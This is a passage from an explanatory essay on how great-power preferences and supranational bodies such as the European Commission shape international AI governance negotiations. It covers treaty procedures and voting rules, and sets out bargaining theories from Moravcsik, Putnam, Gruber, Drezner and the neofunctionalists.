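# How great-power preferences and supranational bodies shape international AI governance negotiations

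## The negotiations, the bodies and the decision rules

International AI governance is the mix of treaties, laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Many of the rules are still under negotiation, and governments disagree even on basic points, such as whether an AI treaty should bind private companies or only public authorities. The governments that wrote the first binding AI treaty, at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, did not agree on a single answer, so each country that joins chooses how it will deal with companies. That result came partly from what the governments wanted and partly from a procedure that required wording all of them could accept.

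Scholars disagree about how much great-power preferences and supranational bodies each matter. Some trace outcomes to the preferences of the strongest states, meaning what their governments want before bargaining starts, whatever positions they announce later. Others give more weight to the organisations in which governments bargain, especially the European Commission, the European Union's executive, because its officials draft texts and interpret rules. Judging between the two views requires knowing who sits in each body and what it needs to pass a text.

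### What governments are negotiating

Three matters come up in one forum after another: which AI models the rules cover, what developers must report, and which technical standards count.

Few governments want to regulate every AI model in the same way. Several identify the most advanced models by their training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and apply extra rules above a threshold. A common threshold would help developers, who sell the same model in many countries and would rather meet one set of requirements than several. Governments disagree about where to set it because any threshold applies to some countries' companies and not others.

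Reporting may cover test results, security measures or accidents. Officials have good reason to share what they learn, because an AI system that goes wrong in one country can do damage in others. But a report on an advanced model may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that an attacker could use, and few governments want a rival to read that information about their leading companies.

Technical standards set out in detail how to do something, such as test a model for bias or keep records of its training data. A common standard lets a company test a product once and sell it in many places. Governments still compete over the content of standards, because a standard close to what a country's companies already do saves those companies the expense of changing. Some standards also involve political choices, such as how much error to tolerate in a system that screens job applicants.

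Governments seldom disagree about the goals of AI governance as such. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from a European think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, compares the United States, China, the EU and a group of "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada and Japan. It finds that they all share six goals, including preventing harm, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation and guarding national security, but rank them differently. CERRE also treats the wish for common global rules as a separate preference, which seems correct because two governments may care equally about safety while only one of them wants common rules. The middle powers, which depend heavily on foreign AI companies, tend to favour common rules and non-binding texts.

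### Three types of body

In an **intergovernmental body**, the member states make the decisions and keep control. One example is the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU countries belong to it, and from the Council of the European Union, where ministers from EU countries vote on EU laws. Its powers over governments that join its AI treaty are modest. Under the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must report within two years on what it has done and must set up its own independent oversight. Parties that disagree over the treaty's meaning settle the matter by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. A party can leave at about three months' notice. Governments cannot be fined under the treaty or forced to join it.

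The United Nations is also intergovernmental, with the partial exception of its Security Council, which can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But governments cast the votes there too, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a decision, so the Council can do little to constrain the states that lead in AI.

A **supranational body** has powers of its own over its member states. Among the organisations that deal with AI, only the EU is supranational in the strict sense, and the Commission is its clearest example. Commissioners must not take instructions from any government. The Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking them, and can fine companies under several of them. One of these is the AI Act of 2024, under which it supervises the developers of general-purpose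 AI models, which can do many different tasks. Its proposals become law only if the Council of the European Union and the elected European Parliament both agree. National security stays with the member states.

A **standards body** writes technical standards, most of them voluntary. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards organisations, some of them private, and many of the experts who draft the standards work for companies. ISO cannot compel anyone to follow its standards. They gain force when a law or contract refers to them, or when customers refuse to buy from suppliers that ignore them. The link to law is more direct in the EU, where the Commission can ask the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a harmonised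 standard. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding law, while a company that does not must prove compliance some other way. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) fits two of the types, since it is a UN agency of member states that also writes voluntary standards.

Companies, universities and campaign groups take part in most of these bodies, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governments still make the decisive choices when a forum sets its agenda, negotiates a text and carries it out. He draws on official documents and on his own attendance at UN and military AI meetings up to the middle of 2025. This is decent evidence about forums that issue voluntary commitments, but much weaker evidence about the EU, where a body that no single government controls enforces the law.

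### How a text gets adopted

**Consensus** means that states adopt a text without a vote because none of them objects strongly enough to prevent it. It does not require unanimity. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for students who simulate UN meetings, explains that a government may let a text through and still state its reservations about parts of it. If 192 members agree but one asks for a vote, there is no consensus.

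The effect of an objection depends on how a body makes decisions. Members of the UN General Assembly can vote, while other bodies may decide only by consensus, which gives every member a veto. Autonomous weapons went through both procedures in the autumn of 2026. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations on such weapons, according to the Red Cross in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The matter then went to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty whose members decide by consensus. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument and left its legal status open. A vote would have overridden Russia on the wording but could not have made it join the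 resulting treaty.

**Qualified majority** is the usual voting rule among EU governments, who use it for about 80 percent of EU legislation. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* guide, a law passes if at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of the 27) vote for it and those states hold at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. Opponents can therefore block a law with either thirteen states of any size or at least four states that together hold over 35 percent of the population. Germany, France and Italy have well over 35 percent between them, but they cannot stop a law unless a fourth government joins them.

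The threshold also depends on who made the proposal. When neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief made it, 72 percent of the states, or 20 of the 27, must agree. Governments therefore find it easier to pass the Commission's proposals than their own, which gives the Commission influence before any vote takes place. On a few sensitive subjects the governments must be unanimous, so each has a veto.

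A **General Assembly majority** is simpler. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote. Most questions need a simple majority, and important ones, such as recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds, as the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* page explains. Abstentions are not counted. In practice, members adopt about 80 percent of resolutions by consensus because resolutions are only recommendations. A government that lost the vote has little reason to follow the text, so sponsors often soften a resolution to win over doubters.

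**Ratification** is the step that turns a signed treaty into an obligation. After a minister or ambassador signs, the country completes whatever approval its own law requires, often a vote in parliament, and the government deposits a formal document accepting the treaty. Most treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect. The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Four more signatories therefore had to ratify, at least three of them from the 15 member states that had signed. Even if all four had done so the next day, the treaty's waiting period would have delayed its entry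 into force until February 2027.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives two possible explanations for the delay in ratifying the treaty. Ratification requires parliamentary time, consultation between ministries and sometimes new domestic law. Governments may also be wary because, once the treaty takes effect, its parties will begin to meet regularly, interpret the text and watch how each of them applies it. Later corrections will be hard to make, since an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

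### Which texts bind

Treaties bind the states that ratify them, and those states must then pass or keep domestic laws that apply to companies and agencies. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, binds companies directly in all 27 member countries, even if a country's minister voted against it. Elsewhere in AI governance, a text that imposes obligations needs the consent of each state it is to bind, so a majority can usually outvote a government only on texts that impose none.

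Most of the output so far is non-binding texts, or soft law, including General Assembly resolutions, summit declarations and the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a report from a Berlin policy institute, contrasts the Council of Europe treaty with the soft-law texts that came before it and notes that negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus on the treaty. Soft law is quick to agree and needs no parliamentary approval, but it commits governments to little. It can still shape binding rules. The treaty's definition of an "artificial intelligence system" follows almost word for word the one OECD governments agreed in 2023.

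The line between treaties and declarations is not entirely sharp. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must already avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. This is more than a declaration requires but far less than full membership does. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio's journalists discuss, calls the AI treaty in its present state "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now its practical effect is to signal support, which earns governments some credit without requiring them to change much at home.

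### The main forums

The table shows the position in early December 2026. No standing organisation runs the talks between the United States and China, so their entry describes how any deal between two states works.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 states | Commission proposes; governments pass by qualified majority, with the Parliament's agreement | Yes, states and companies |
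| Council of Europe AI treaty | Open to the 46 member states, the EU and the outside states that helped to write it | Consensus on the text, then ratification by each signatory | Yes, for those that ratify; not yet in force |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Usually no vote; otherwise a simple or two-thirds majority | No |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 states | Consensus | Only a protocol binds, and only states that accept it |
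| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | Consensus | Its AI principles do not |
| G7 | United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada; the EU takes part | Consensus | No |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | No |
| ISO and IEC | National standards organisations | Drafting by consensus, then a vote of national members | No, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
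| CEN and CENELEC | Standards organisations of the EU countries and some neighbours | Weighted vote of national members | No, but a harmonised standard eases compliance with EU law |
| ITU | States, with companies and universities taking part | Consensus in practice | Its technical recommendations do not |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Only if both choose |

Nearly every government has a vote in the General Assembly, which makes recommendations, but far fewer had a say in the texts that other countries now copy. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point out that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles are spreading although most countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific had no part in them.

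## How strong states' preferences and outside options decide a deal

According to one family of theories, a country's influence over international rules depends on what its government would lose if talks failed. A government's **outside option** is what it gets without an agreement, and a government with a good one can demand more before it signs.

The best-known theory of this kind is **liberal intergovernmentalism**. Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, set it out in a 1993 article and tested it in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), a study of the main bargains that built the European Union between 1955 and 1992. "Liberal" refers to a school of international relations which holds that a society's interests shape its government's foreign policy, not to party politics. Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, count more than fourteen thousand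 citations of the article and the book.

Moravcsik (2018), in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*, restates the theory as a sequence in which governments form their preferences, bargain over the substance of a deal, and then design institutions to protect what they have agreed. He explains each step separately, so a critic can accept his account of bargaining but reject his account of preferences.

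### What governments want

Moravcsik assumes that governments want above all to stay in office, so they respond to the groups that can help or hurt them, such as firms, workers, taxpayers and voters. What those groups want depends on how an issue ties them to other countries. An exporter wants access to foreign markets, while a firm that fears foreign competitors wants protection. Governments therefore seldom have one general attitude to cooperation, and the same government may, for example, want common rules on food safety but refuse them on tax.

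Producers do not always win, since governments also have to consider budgets, safety and other voters. Moravcsik's example is French farm policy in the 1960s. French farm groups would have liked national subsidies, but buying up their surpluses would have strained the budget. President de Gaulle disliked supranational institutions, but he accepted a European farm policy because it opened the protected German market to French food.

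Economic interests did not explain everything even in Moravcsik's own research, which covered five major decisions in three countries, or fifteen cases. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig report in *Liberal Intergovernmentalism* that economic forces were important in all fifteen, but that geopolitics and ideology had an important secondary influence in half. Without that influence, the result might have been the opposite in at least three cases.

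The theory is weakest when the affected groups are scattered and nobody can foresee a policy's effects. Moravcsik concedes that beliefs, mistakes and symbolic politics may then explain more than interests do. Much of AI policy fits this description. A few companies bear the cost of a reporting rule and can estimate it, but the harm the rule might prevent is uncertain and would fall on people who have not organised. The theory should therefore predict how governments protect their AI companies better than how they respond to risks that have not yet materialised.

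### How unequal dependence settles the bargain

Most worthwhile negotiations offer something to everyone, and the parties disagree over how to divide the gains. In his 1993 article, Moravcsik argued that governments settle on the lowest common denominator, meaning whatever the least willing government would accept. By 1998 he had replaced this with a model from the mathematician John Nash.

Suppose that two governments, A and B, can create benefits worth S by cooperating, and that without a deal they get d₁ and d₂. Nash showed in 1950 that only one division meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, it treats identical parties identically, it does not depend on the units in which each party measures its benefits, and it does not change when somebody removes options that the parties would not have chosen anyway. That division maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside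 options, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂). When the parties can divide S freely, the answer is simple:

x₁ = d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2

x₂ = d₂ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2

Each side gets its outside option plus half of whatever gain remains. The table applies the formula to a deal worth 10.

| A's outside option | B's outside option | Gain left to share | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
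| 9.5 | 1 | None | No deal | No deal |

In the top row, an equal split would give each government 5. A would gain only 1 by signing while B would gain 4, so only A can credibly threaten to leave. B therefore gives up 1.5 to keep A in the deal. Political scientists call this **asymmetrical interdependence**, where both sides benefit from a deal but one needs it more and makes concessions to get it.

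When A's outside option rises from 4 to 7, A's share rises by half as much, from 6.5 to 8. A could gain the same amount by making B's outside option worse by 3, which is one reason governments threaten each other with tariffs and sanctions. In the bottom row, the two governments can get a total of 10.5 without a deal but only 10 with one, so no agreement can satisfy both. A strong state's advantage lies in the middle of the range, where it could do without the agreement but would still be slightly better off with it.

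A large home market usually gives a state a good outside option, because foreign firms will want to sell there with or without a treaty. But Moravcsik points out that a small country can also drive a hard bargain when it has little to gain or when a powerful group at home opposes the deal. He finds that governments in the EU's history have threatened to veto proposals, to withhold money and to form a smaller group without a reluctant government.

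He also holds that governments have the experts and information to find good deals on their own, so officials of a body such as the Commission seldom change the result. Defenders of supranational bodies dispute this.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula rests on assumptions that real negotiations often break.

An equal split of the gain beyond both sides' outside options requires that they be equally patient. If A discounts future benefits at 5 percent a year and B at 10 percent, then under standard bargaining theory A gets two-thirds of that gain instead of half. If the deal is worth 10 in total and the outside options are 4 and 1, A gets about 7.3 and B about 2.7. A government facing an election or a deadline is like B, the less patient side.

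It also requires **side payments**, since the two governments must be able to divide the 10 in any way they like, and many legal texts do not allow this. If the only workable treaty gives A 3 and B 7, A will refuse because it can get 4 without a deal, even though the total is twice what the two can get separately. The deal then fails unless B offers A at least 1 in some other form, such as money or a trade concession.

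Finally, each government must **know the other's outside option**. Suppose B cannot tell whether A's is 4 or 7. An offer of 6.5 will fail if it is 7. An offer of 8 will succeed either way, but if A's outside option is 4, B will have given up 1.5 more than it would have with the lower offer. A has an incentive to claim 7 in either case, so B has reason to doubt the claim. Talks can then drag on or collapse even when a good deal exists.

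What counts as an outside option depends on what puts pressure on the parties to agree, as the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky pointed out in 1986. If the pressure comes from delay, what matters is what each side gets while the talks continue, and if it comes from the risk that the talks break down, what matters is what each side gets afterwards. A government that keeps its own rules during a negotiation, and would keep them if the talks failed, is in much the same position either way. A threat to walk out and join some other agreement is weaker, because the government must still convince the others that it would be better off doing so.

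### Institutions as a way of keeping promises

Once governments have agreed how to divide the gains from a deal, they have to worry about whether everyone will comply. Moravcsik distinguishes two situations. When nobody gains by breaking a rule, as with many technical standards, governments need little more than a place to meet and share information. When each government would like to cheat quietly while the others comply, they need a body that can monitor them and sometimes overrule them, so they may accept majority voting or give powers to officials and judges.

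This explains why EU governments have handed over power even in some of their most sensitive areas, including money and farming, where both the gains from cooperation and the temptation to cheat were large. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig argue that handing over power also puts an issue out of reach of voters and lobbies that would later press the government not to comply.

By 2018 Moravcsik thought he had overstated the need for such delegation. Governments have found many looser ways to keep promises, including informal rules, committees that supervise the Commission, and opt-outs. The body they create will be as strong as they want it to be, at least at first, but it can later develop in ways they did not intend.

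### How weakness at home can help abroad

Moravcsik's model treats each government as a single actor, while Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) examines the bargaining within each country. In Putnam's model, a negotiator plays a **two-level game**, bargaining with foreign negotiators at one table and with domestic legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. Any deal must be acceptable at both tables. Putnam calls the range of agreements that would win approval at home the **win-set**.

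A large win-set makes agreement easier but weakens the negotiator, because the other side knows the negotiator can concede more. A negotiator with a small win-set can resist pressure by saying that the legislature would never accept a proposal, provided the other side believes it. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. The economist Thomas Schelling had described this logic in 1960, and Putnam concludes from it that the diplomats of a secure dictatorship bargain at a disadvantage, since nobody believes that their public constrains them.

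In the worked example, B got 3.5 under the Nash formula. If B's parliament will reject anything below 5, any deal that passes gives B at least 5, and A will still sign because it keeps more than its outside option of 4. If the parliament insists on 6.5, A will not accept any deal that could pass, and the talks fail. Hug and Koenig (2002) note that, across the formal research, the advantage generally goes to a government whose domestic constraint the others know only in part.

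Constraints at home can also make a government break its word unintentionally, when its legislature refuses to ratify the deal. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. If partners fear it, they will ask for more in return or decline to negotiate. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States, where most citizens lose little when talks fail, to make fewer agreements than others and to drive harder bargains in those they make.

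Domestic divisions can sometimes help a deal. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised extra public spending, Japan promised to pursue faster growth and the United States promised to free its oil prices. In each country, a minority inside the government already wanted the measure and used foreign pressure to get it through. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end, though he privately favoured the spending. A simple ranking of national preferences would have missed this, because Germany's position depended on which side prevailed at home, and the negotiation helped to decide that.

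### Fighting over which rule, and for how long

Some negotiations have little to do with cheating. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner studied broadcasting, satellite imaging, radio frequencies and telecommunications. He found that where countries needed common rules, they agreed on that need but fought over which rules to adopt. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. Suppose countries A and B each have a preferred standard. If both adopt A's, A gets 3 and B gets 2. If both adopt B's, the figures are reversed. If they adopt different standards, both get nothing. Neither would break a common standard once it was in place, but each would like that standard to be its own.

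Strong states can use their power to shape international cooperation. A strong state may decide who takes part, adopt its standard first and leave others to follow, or link the subject to another on which its partners are vulnerable. Krasner found that governments created no effective common regime in areas such as satellite imaging, where strong states could act alone as they pleased. Weaker states won some changes on radio frequencies, where they could cause interference and had votes in the ITU.

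Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting problems into those about choosing a rule and those about enforcing it, because nearly every agreement involves both. Governments must choose one of many possible treaties and then make sure that everyone complies. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating becomes less attractive, because the others can retaliate for years. But agreeing on a treaty becomes harder, because governments have more reason to fight over a rule that will last.

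Fearon models the choice between two treaties as a war of attrition. Each government prefers a different treaty and waits for the other to give in, and both lose the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. The government that loses less by waiting is more powerful and holds out longer. In one of his examples, winning is worth 20 percent more than giving in, and leaders discount future benefits by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium of the model, the governments settle within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average wait is one year. If leaders discount by only 2 percent a year, his formula gives an average wait of five years, because more patient leaders put more value on the future benefits of winning and lose less by waiting.

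The history of trade talks fits this reasonably well. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, the important concessions came just before the negotiating authority that Congress had granted the American government ran out. The Uruguay Round missed the equivalent deadline in 1990 and another in 1993, while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies.

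Fearon acknowledges a serious limitation of his model, which is that it allows only two possible treaties. When governments can offer any compromise in between, some versions of the theory predict long delays and others a quick deal. His argument is therefore better evidence that durable rules can produce a standoff than that they usually will.

Governments have no reason to bargain seriously over the wording of an international rule that nobody expects to be enforceable. They may sign vague commitments quickly, so a lack of dispute over a text is weak evidence of how far they agree.

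### Moving first

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber rejects the assumption, shared by all the arguments so far, that a government signs because the deal is better than the situation it started from. He argues that strong states can sometimes go ahead without the others and, by doing so, make it impossible to keep the status quo. Those left outside then have to choose between joining and staying out under worse conditions than before.

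Suppose the status quo is worth 5 to a country. Its larger neighbours then form a club that diverts trade and investment to its members. Staying out is now worth 2 and joining is worth 3. The country joins voluntarily and is better off than if it had stayed out, but worse off than if the club had never existed. The neighbours can bring this about without threatening anybody, as long as they would benefit from the club even if nobody else joined. Gruber calls this advantage "go-it-alone power".

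Gruber uses the argument to explain why Italy and Britain joined the European Monetary System after France and Germany had committed to it, and why Mexico sought a trade agreement with the United States once Canada had one. To support it, he has to show that the latecomers would have preferred the earlier situation, which is difficult because leaders tend to praise what they join. The mechanism still deserves to be taken seriously. In the Nash formula, outside options are fixed before bargaining begins. Gruber adds that a state strong enough to act alone can set other countries' outside options, and may have done so long before formal talks open.

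### When the great powers agree and when they do not

Gruber's strong states agree among themselves, while Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) examines what happens when they disagree. He defines a great power in regulation as one with a large home market that does not depend heavily on foreign trade. In the period he studied, these were the United States and the EU. Foreign firms adapt to the rules of such a market because they need access to it, and their own governments then have less reason to keep different rules.

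Drezner concludes that agreement among the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. Its form also depends on whether other states share the great powers' aims.

| | Other states broadly share the great powers' aims | Other states oppose them |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | *Harmonised standards*: common rules that most states apply willingly | *Club standards*: the great powers write rules in a small forum and press others to adopt them |
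| **Great powers disagree** | *Rival standards*: each great power recruits followers for its own rules | *Sham standards*: governments sign a common text that nobody enforces |

Drezner's "harmonised standards" are rules that countries have in common, and are unrelated to the European standards of the same name. His main example of club standards is international finance, where the rich countries drew up codes in small groups and then pressed poorer countries to adopt them. His example of rival standards is genetically modified food, where the United States and the EU each tried to win other countries over to its approach.

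Drezner's claim that great-power agreement is sufficient is more doubtful than his claim that it is necessary. Agreement may be sufficient in finance, where the great powers can shut a defiant country out of their markets, but this is less obvious for activities a small country can carry on without those markets. The necessary condition is harder to meet now than in 2007, because China's market has become large enough to fit Drezner's definition of a great power, at least on size. Global AI rules would therefore need three governments to agree where he counted two.

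### Evidence from trade talks and EU law

Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) suggests that these theories can hold even in the many international bodies that give every member a veto. It studied how governments opened and closed rounds of trade negotiations under the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), both of which worked by consensus. Steinberg found that weaker states had real influence when a round began, because the agenda had to be acceptable to everyone. The United States and the European Community later dominated the drafting, and bargaining power decided the binding rules that emerged when a round closed.

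The end of the Uruguay Round, in 1994, is his most striking case. Many developing countries disliked parts of the package, especially its intellectual property rules. The United States and the European Community joined the new WTO, with all its agreements, and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their obligation to extend their best tariff rates to every GATT member. A country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. Each developing country still had its veto, but using it would have achieved very little, which makes the case a nearly pure example of Gruber's mechanism.

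Steinberg also explains that strong states put up with consensus because they learn from the discussions what other governments will accept, which helps them draft a text that will pass. His cases are few, however, and strong states got their way in them because they could withdraw something valuable that the others already had. An AI treaty contains no such benefit unless a strong state ties the treaty to market access or chip supplies.

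*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and three colleagues, offers evidence on a larger scale. The researchers took 66 Commission proposals containing 162 disputed points. For each point, they asked experts in Brussels to place every government, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, and to estimate how much each cared. They then used competing models to predict the results. Models based on formal procedure, such as who may propose and who may amend, did worse than models that averaged everyone's positions, weighted by power and by how much the issue mattered to each. Moravcsik takes this as confirmation that formal rules do not alter outcomes much.

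That reading goes a little too far. The averaging models give weight to the Commission and the Parliament as well as to governments. Christopher Achen, one of the editors, showed that such an average approximates the Nash solution when everyone regards failure as very bad. Differences between outside options hardly matter then, so we can learn little from the data about what happens when one party could comfortably walk away. Unlike a new treaty on AI, everyday EU law-making is also a long series of deals among governments that will soon meet again.

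The negotiations for the EU's Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997, provide a closer test. Slapin, another political scientist, estimated each member state's bargaining strength from data on what it wanted. Large states were no stronger than the average member. Governments that faced difficult ratification at home did better, as Putnam's argument would suggest, and so did those that wanted less integration. Supranational actors had little power. These results fit the theory of outside options well, because a government that is content with the status quo loses little when a treaty fails.

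### Are preferences read back from the outcome?

All these theories become unfalsifiable if the analyst infers states' preferences from the final text. Whatever the text says, the analyst can find a strong state it suits and conclude that the state wanted this outcome and used its power to secure it.

Moravcsik replies that scholars must state their theories of preference formation openly and test them against one another. *Explaining the Treaty of Amsterdam* (Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis, 1999) does this by testing whether general ideology or the particular issue mattered more to governments' positions. General ideology would have made each government consistently for or against integration, but the paper finds that their stances varied by issue, according to what each could achieve alone. Germany, which received a disproportionate share of immigrants to the EU, pressed for a common immigration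 policy, while Britain and Ireland, which had stronger control of their borders, resisted one.

They then checked whether Britain, France and Germany changed their stated positions during the talks, tracking 40 issues through eight reports between April 1996 and May 1997. Of the 120 national positions, six reversed. The Commission's planners had also predicted the likely area of agreement before the negotiations began, and their prediction was largely accurate, which would have been unlikely if governments had been forming their positions during the talks.

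The evidence is good but not conclusive. A government that keeps the same position throughout a negotiation may be bluffing the whole time. Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis admit that some governments announced no position until late, and that Britain and France opposed giving the EU sole authority over trade talks on services although their service industries stood to gain. Negotiations can also change what a country wants. Putnam quotes a German official who prepared the Bonn summit as writing that "the definition of its interests can change through a summit".

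Analysts can infer a state's preferences from evidence that predates the negotiations, such as existing national laws, internal papers, and submissions from companies and campaign groups. Opening statements at the talks are less reliable, since a government may initially ask for more than it expects to get. If no earlier evidence exists, analysts should say that the preference is unknown.

### Predictions for AI negotiations

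Applied to AI, the theories give the following expectations.

- The final text will lie closest to the documented preferences of the governments that would lose least without it. If one of them improves its outside option during the talks, the others will concede more.
- When leading states can do almost as well alone, there will be no agreement, or only one that asks nothing new of them.
- The United States, China and the EU will each have to agree before any global rule takes effect in practice. If they differ, there will be competing sets of rules, or a common text without enforcement.
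- A strong state or bloc that legislates first will draw others towards its rules, including some that would have preferred no rules at all.
- Governments with difficult legislatures will win concessions in the drafting and will then be slow to ratify.
- Bargaining will be hardest over rules that are precise, enforceable and likely to last. Vague declarations will pass quickly.
- Governments will give a body real powers of enforcement only where they gain a lot from others' compliance and have reason to fear cheating.

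## How a supranational body can change the result

Liberal intergovernmentalists expect governments to stay in control of the organisations they create. Neofunctionalists, their oldest opponents, expect governments to lose some of that control as a supranational body acquires its own allies, expertise and legal authority, which it can use to obtain rules that its founders would not have agreed on.

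### How integration spreads

The American political scientist Ernst Haas developed **neofunctionalism** in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. Six countries had founded this forerunner of the EU in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" (quoted in Niemann and Schmitter 2009).

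The process starts when governments give a central body a limited task. Because the body now makes decisions that matter to companies, trade unions and parties, they lobby it and form associations across borders. If it gives them useful rules, they ask for more.

**Spillover** occurs when a common policy cannot achieve its aim unless it extends to a neighbouring area. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, in *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, give the example of trade in goods. After the European Community abolished tariffs and quotas between its members, differing national product rules still kept exporters' goods out. One importer went to court because Germany would not let it sell Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with less alcohol than German law required. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled for the importer and held that countries must generally admit goods lawfully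 sold elsewhere in the Community. The Community then passed legislation based on this principle, known as mutual recognition.

When a policy needs wider supranational powers to work, governments can live with an incomplete policy or abandon it, though early neofunctionalists sometimes wrote as if the need would produce the powers. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew France from most Community meetings for six months, and the compromise that ended his boycott gave each government an informal veto where it claimed a vital interest. By 1975 Haas himself called the theory obsolete in Western Europe. Moravcsik objects in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* that the early versions were so broad and loose that no evidence could refute them.

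The theory returned in the 1990s in a narrower form. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet (1998), in *European Integration and Supranational Governance*, set aside the question of loyalties and tried to explain only the growth of **supranational governance**, the capacity of EU bodies to make, interpret and enforce rules. In their account, separate national rules are an expense for people who trade, invest or work across borders. These people press their own governments for common rules, but they can also go directly to the Commission or the Court. The two scholars and their colleagues found that trade between members, litigation, legislation and the number of Brussels lobby groups all rose through the 1960s and 1970s, when integration had supposedly stalled. Common rules also came earlier and went further in areas with more cross-border business.

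Moravcsik would expect much of this too. Exporters lobby their own ministers, who may then agree on common rules without help from Brussels. Neofunctionalists therefore have to show that EU officials or judges used this demand to do something the governments would not have done themselves.

### What officials can use, and when it works

**Proposing the text** gives a supranational body the most influence when the voting rules protect its proposal from amendment. Suppose seven governments want rules of different strictness, from 1 for the laxest government to 7 for the strictest, and having no rule counts as 0. Each government will vote for any rule closer to its ideal than 0 is. The Commission would like 9 and needs five votes. The government that wants 3 is decisive because the four stricter governments need its vote, and it will accept anything below 6. The Commission can therefore propose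 5.9 and win.

If any five governments could amend the proposal, they would pull it back to somewhere between 3 and 5. But EU governments usually need unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's will, and here the strictest two would refuse. If adoption also required unanimity, the laxest government would be decisive and the Commission could get no more than 1.9. So the Commission's advantage depends on a monopoly over proposals, on majority voting, and on a rule that makes a proposal harder to amend than to adopt. Hardly any organisation other than the EU combines all three. Even in the EU, the advantage is probably smaller than in this example, since formal procedure predicted results poorly in Thomson's study of EU law-making.

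Drafting without these protections gives officials much less influence. In the 1960s the Commission wrote many of the proposals for the common farm policy. It wanted low prices and openness to imports, but the governments chose high prices and protection. Moravcsik points out in *A New Statecraft* (1999) that the Commission stayed involved only by changing its drafts to suit the governments.

**Holding information that governments lack** more often comes from following all of a complicated subject, while each government follows part of it, than from having secrets. The German political scientist Volker Eichener found this in EU rules on workplace safety, where expert committees prepared the texts and the Commission coordinated the committees. The resulting rules were often stricter than the existing law of any member state. Pierson (1994), in *The Path to European Integration*, notes that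 southern countries faced the highest adjustment costs but had few specialists to send, and those they sent either joined the consensus or could not keep up with the work.

**Chairing and brokering** require governments to trust the broker and tell it what they would accept. Moravcsik doubts they often do. A government that hides its minimum terms from its rivals has the same reason to hide them from a mediator, and the Commission is seldom neutral, because it usually wants more integration than most governments do. Ministers from a small country can mediate just as well. Jacques Delors, the Commission's president from 1985 to 1995, chaired the committee of central bank governors that planned Europe's monetary union. None of the committee members Moravcsik interviewed, including Delors, could recall a significant proposal that Delors had introduced or vetoed, although one of his associates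 claimed he had written every phrase of the committee's report.

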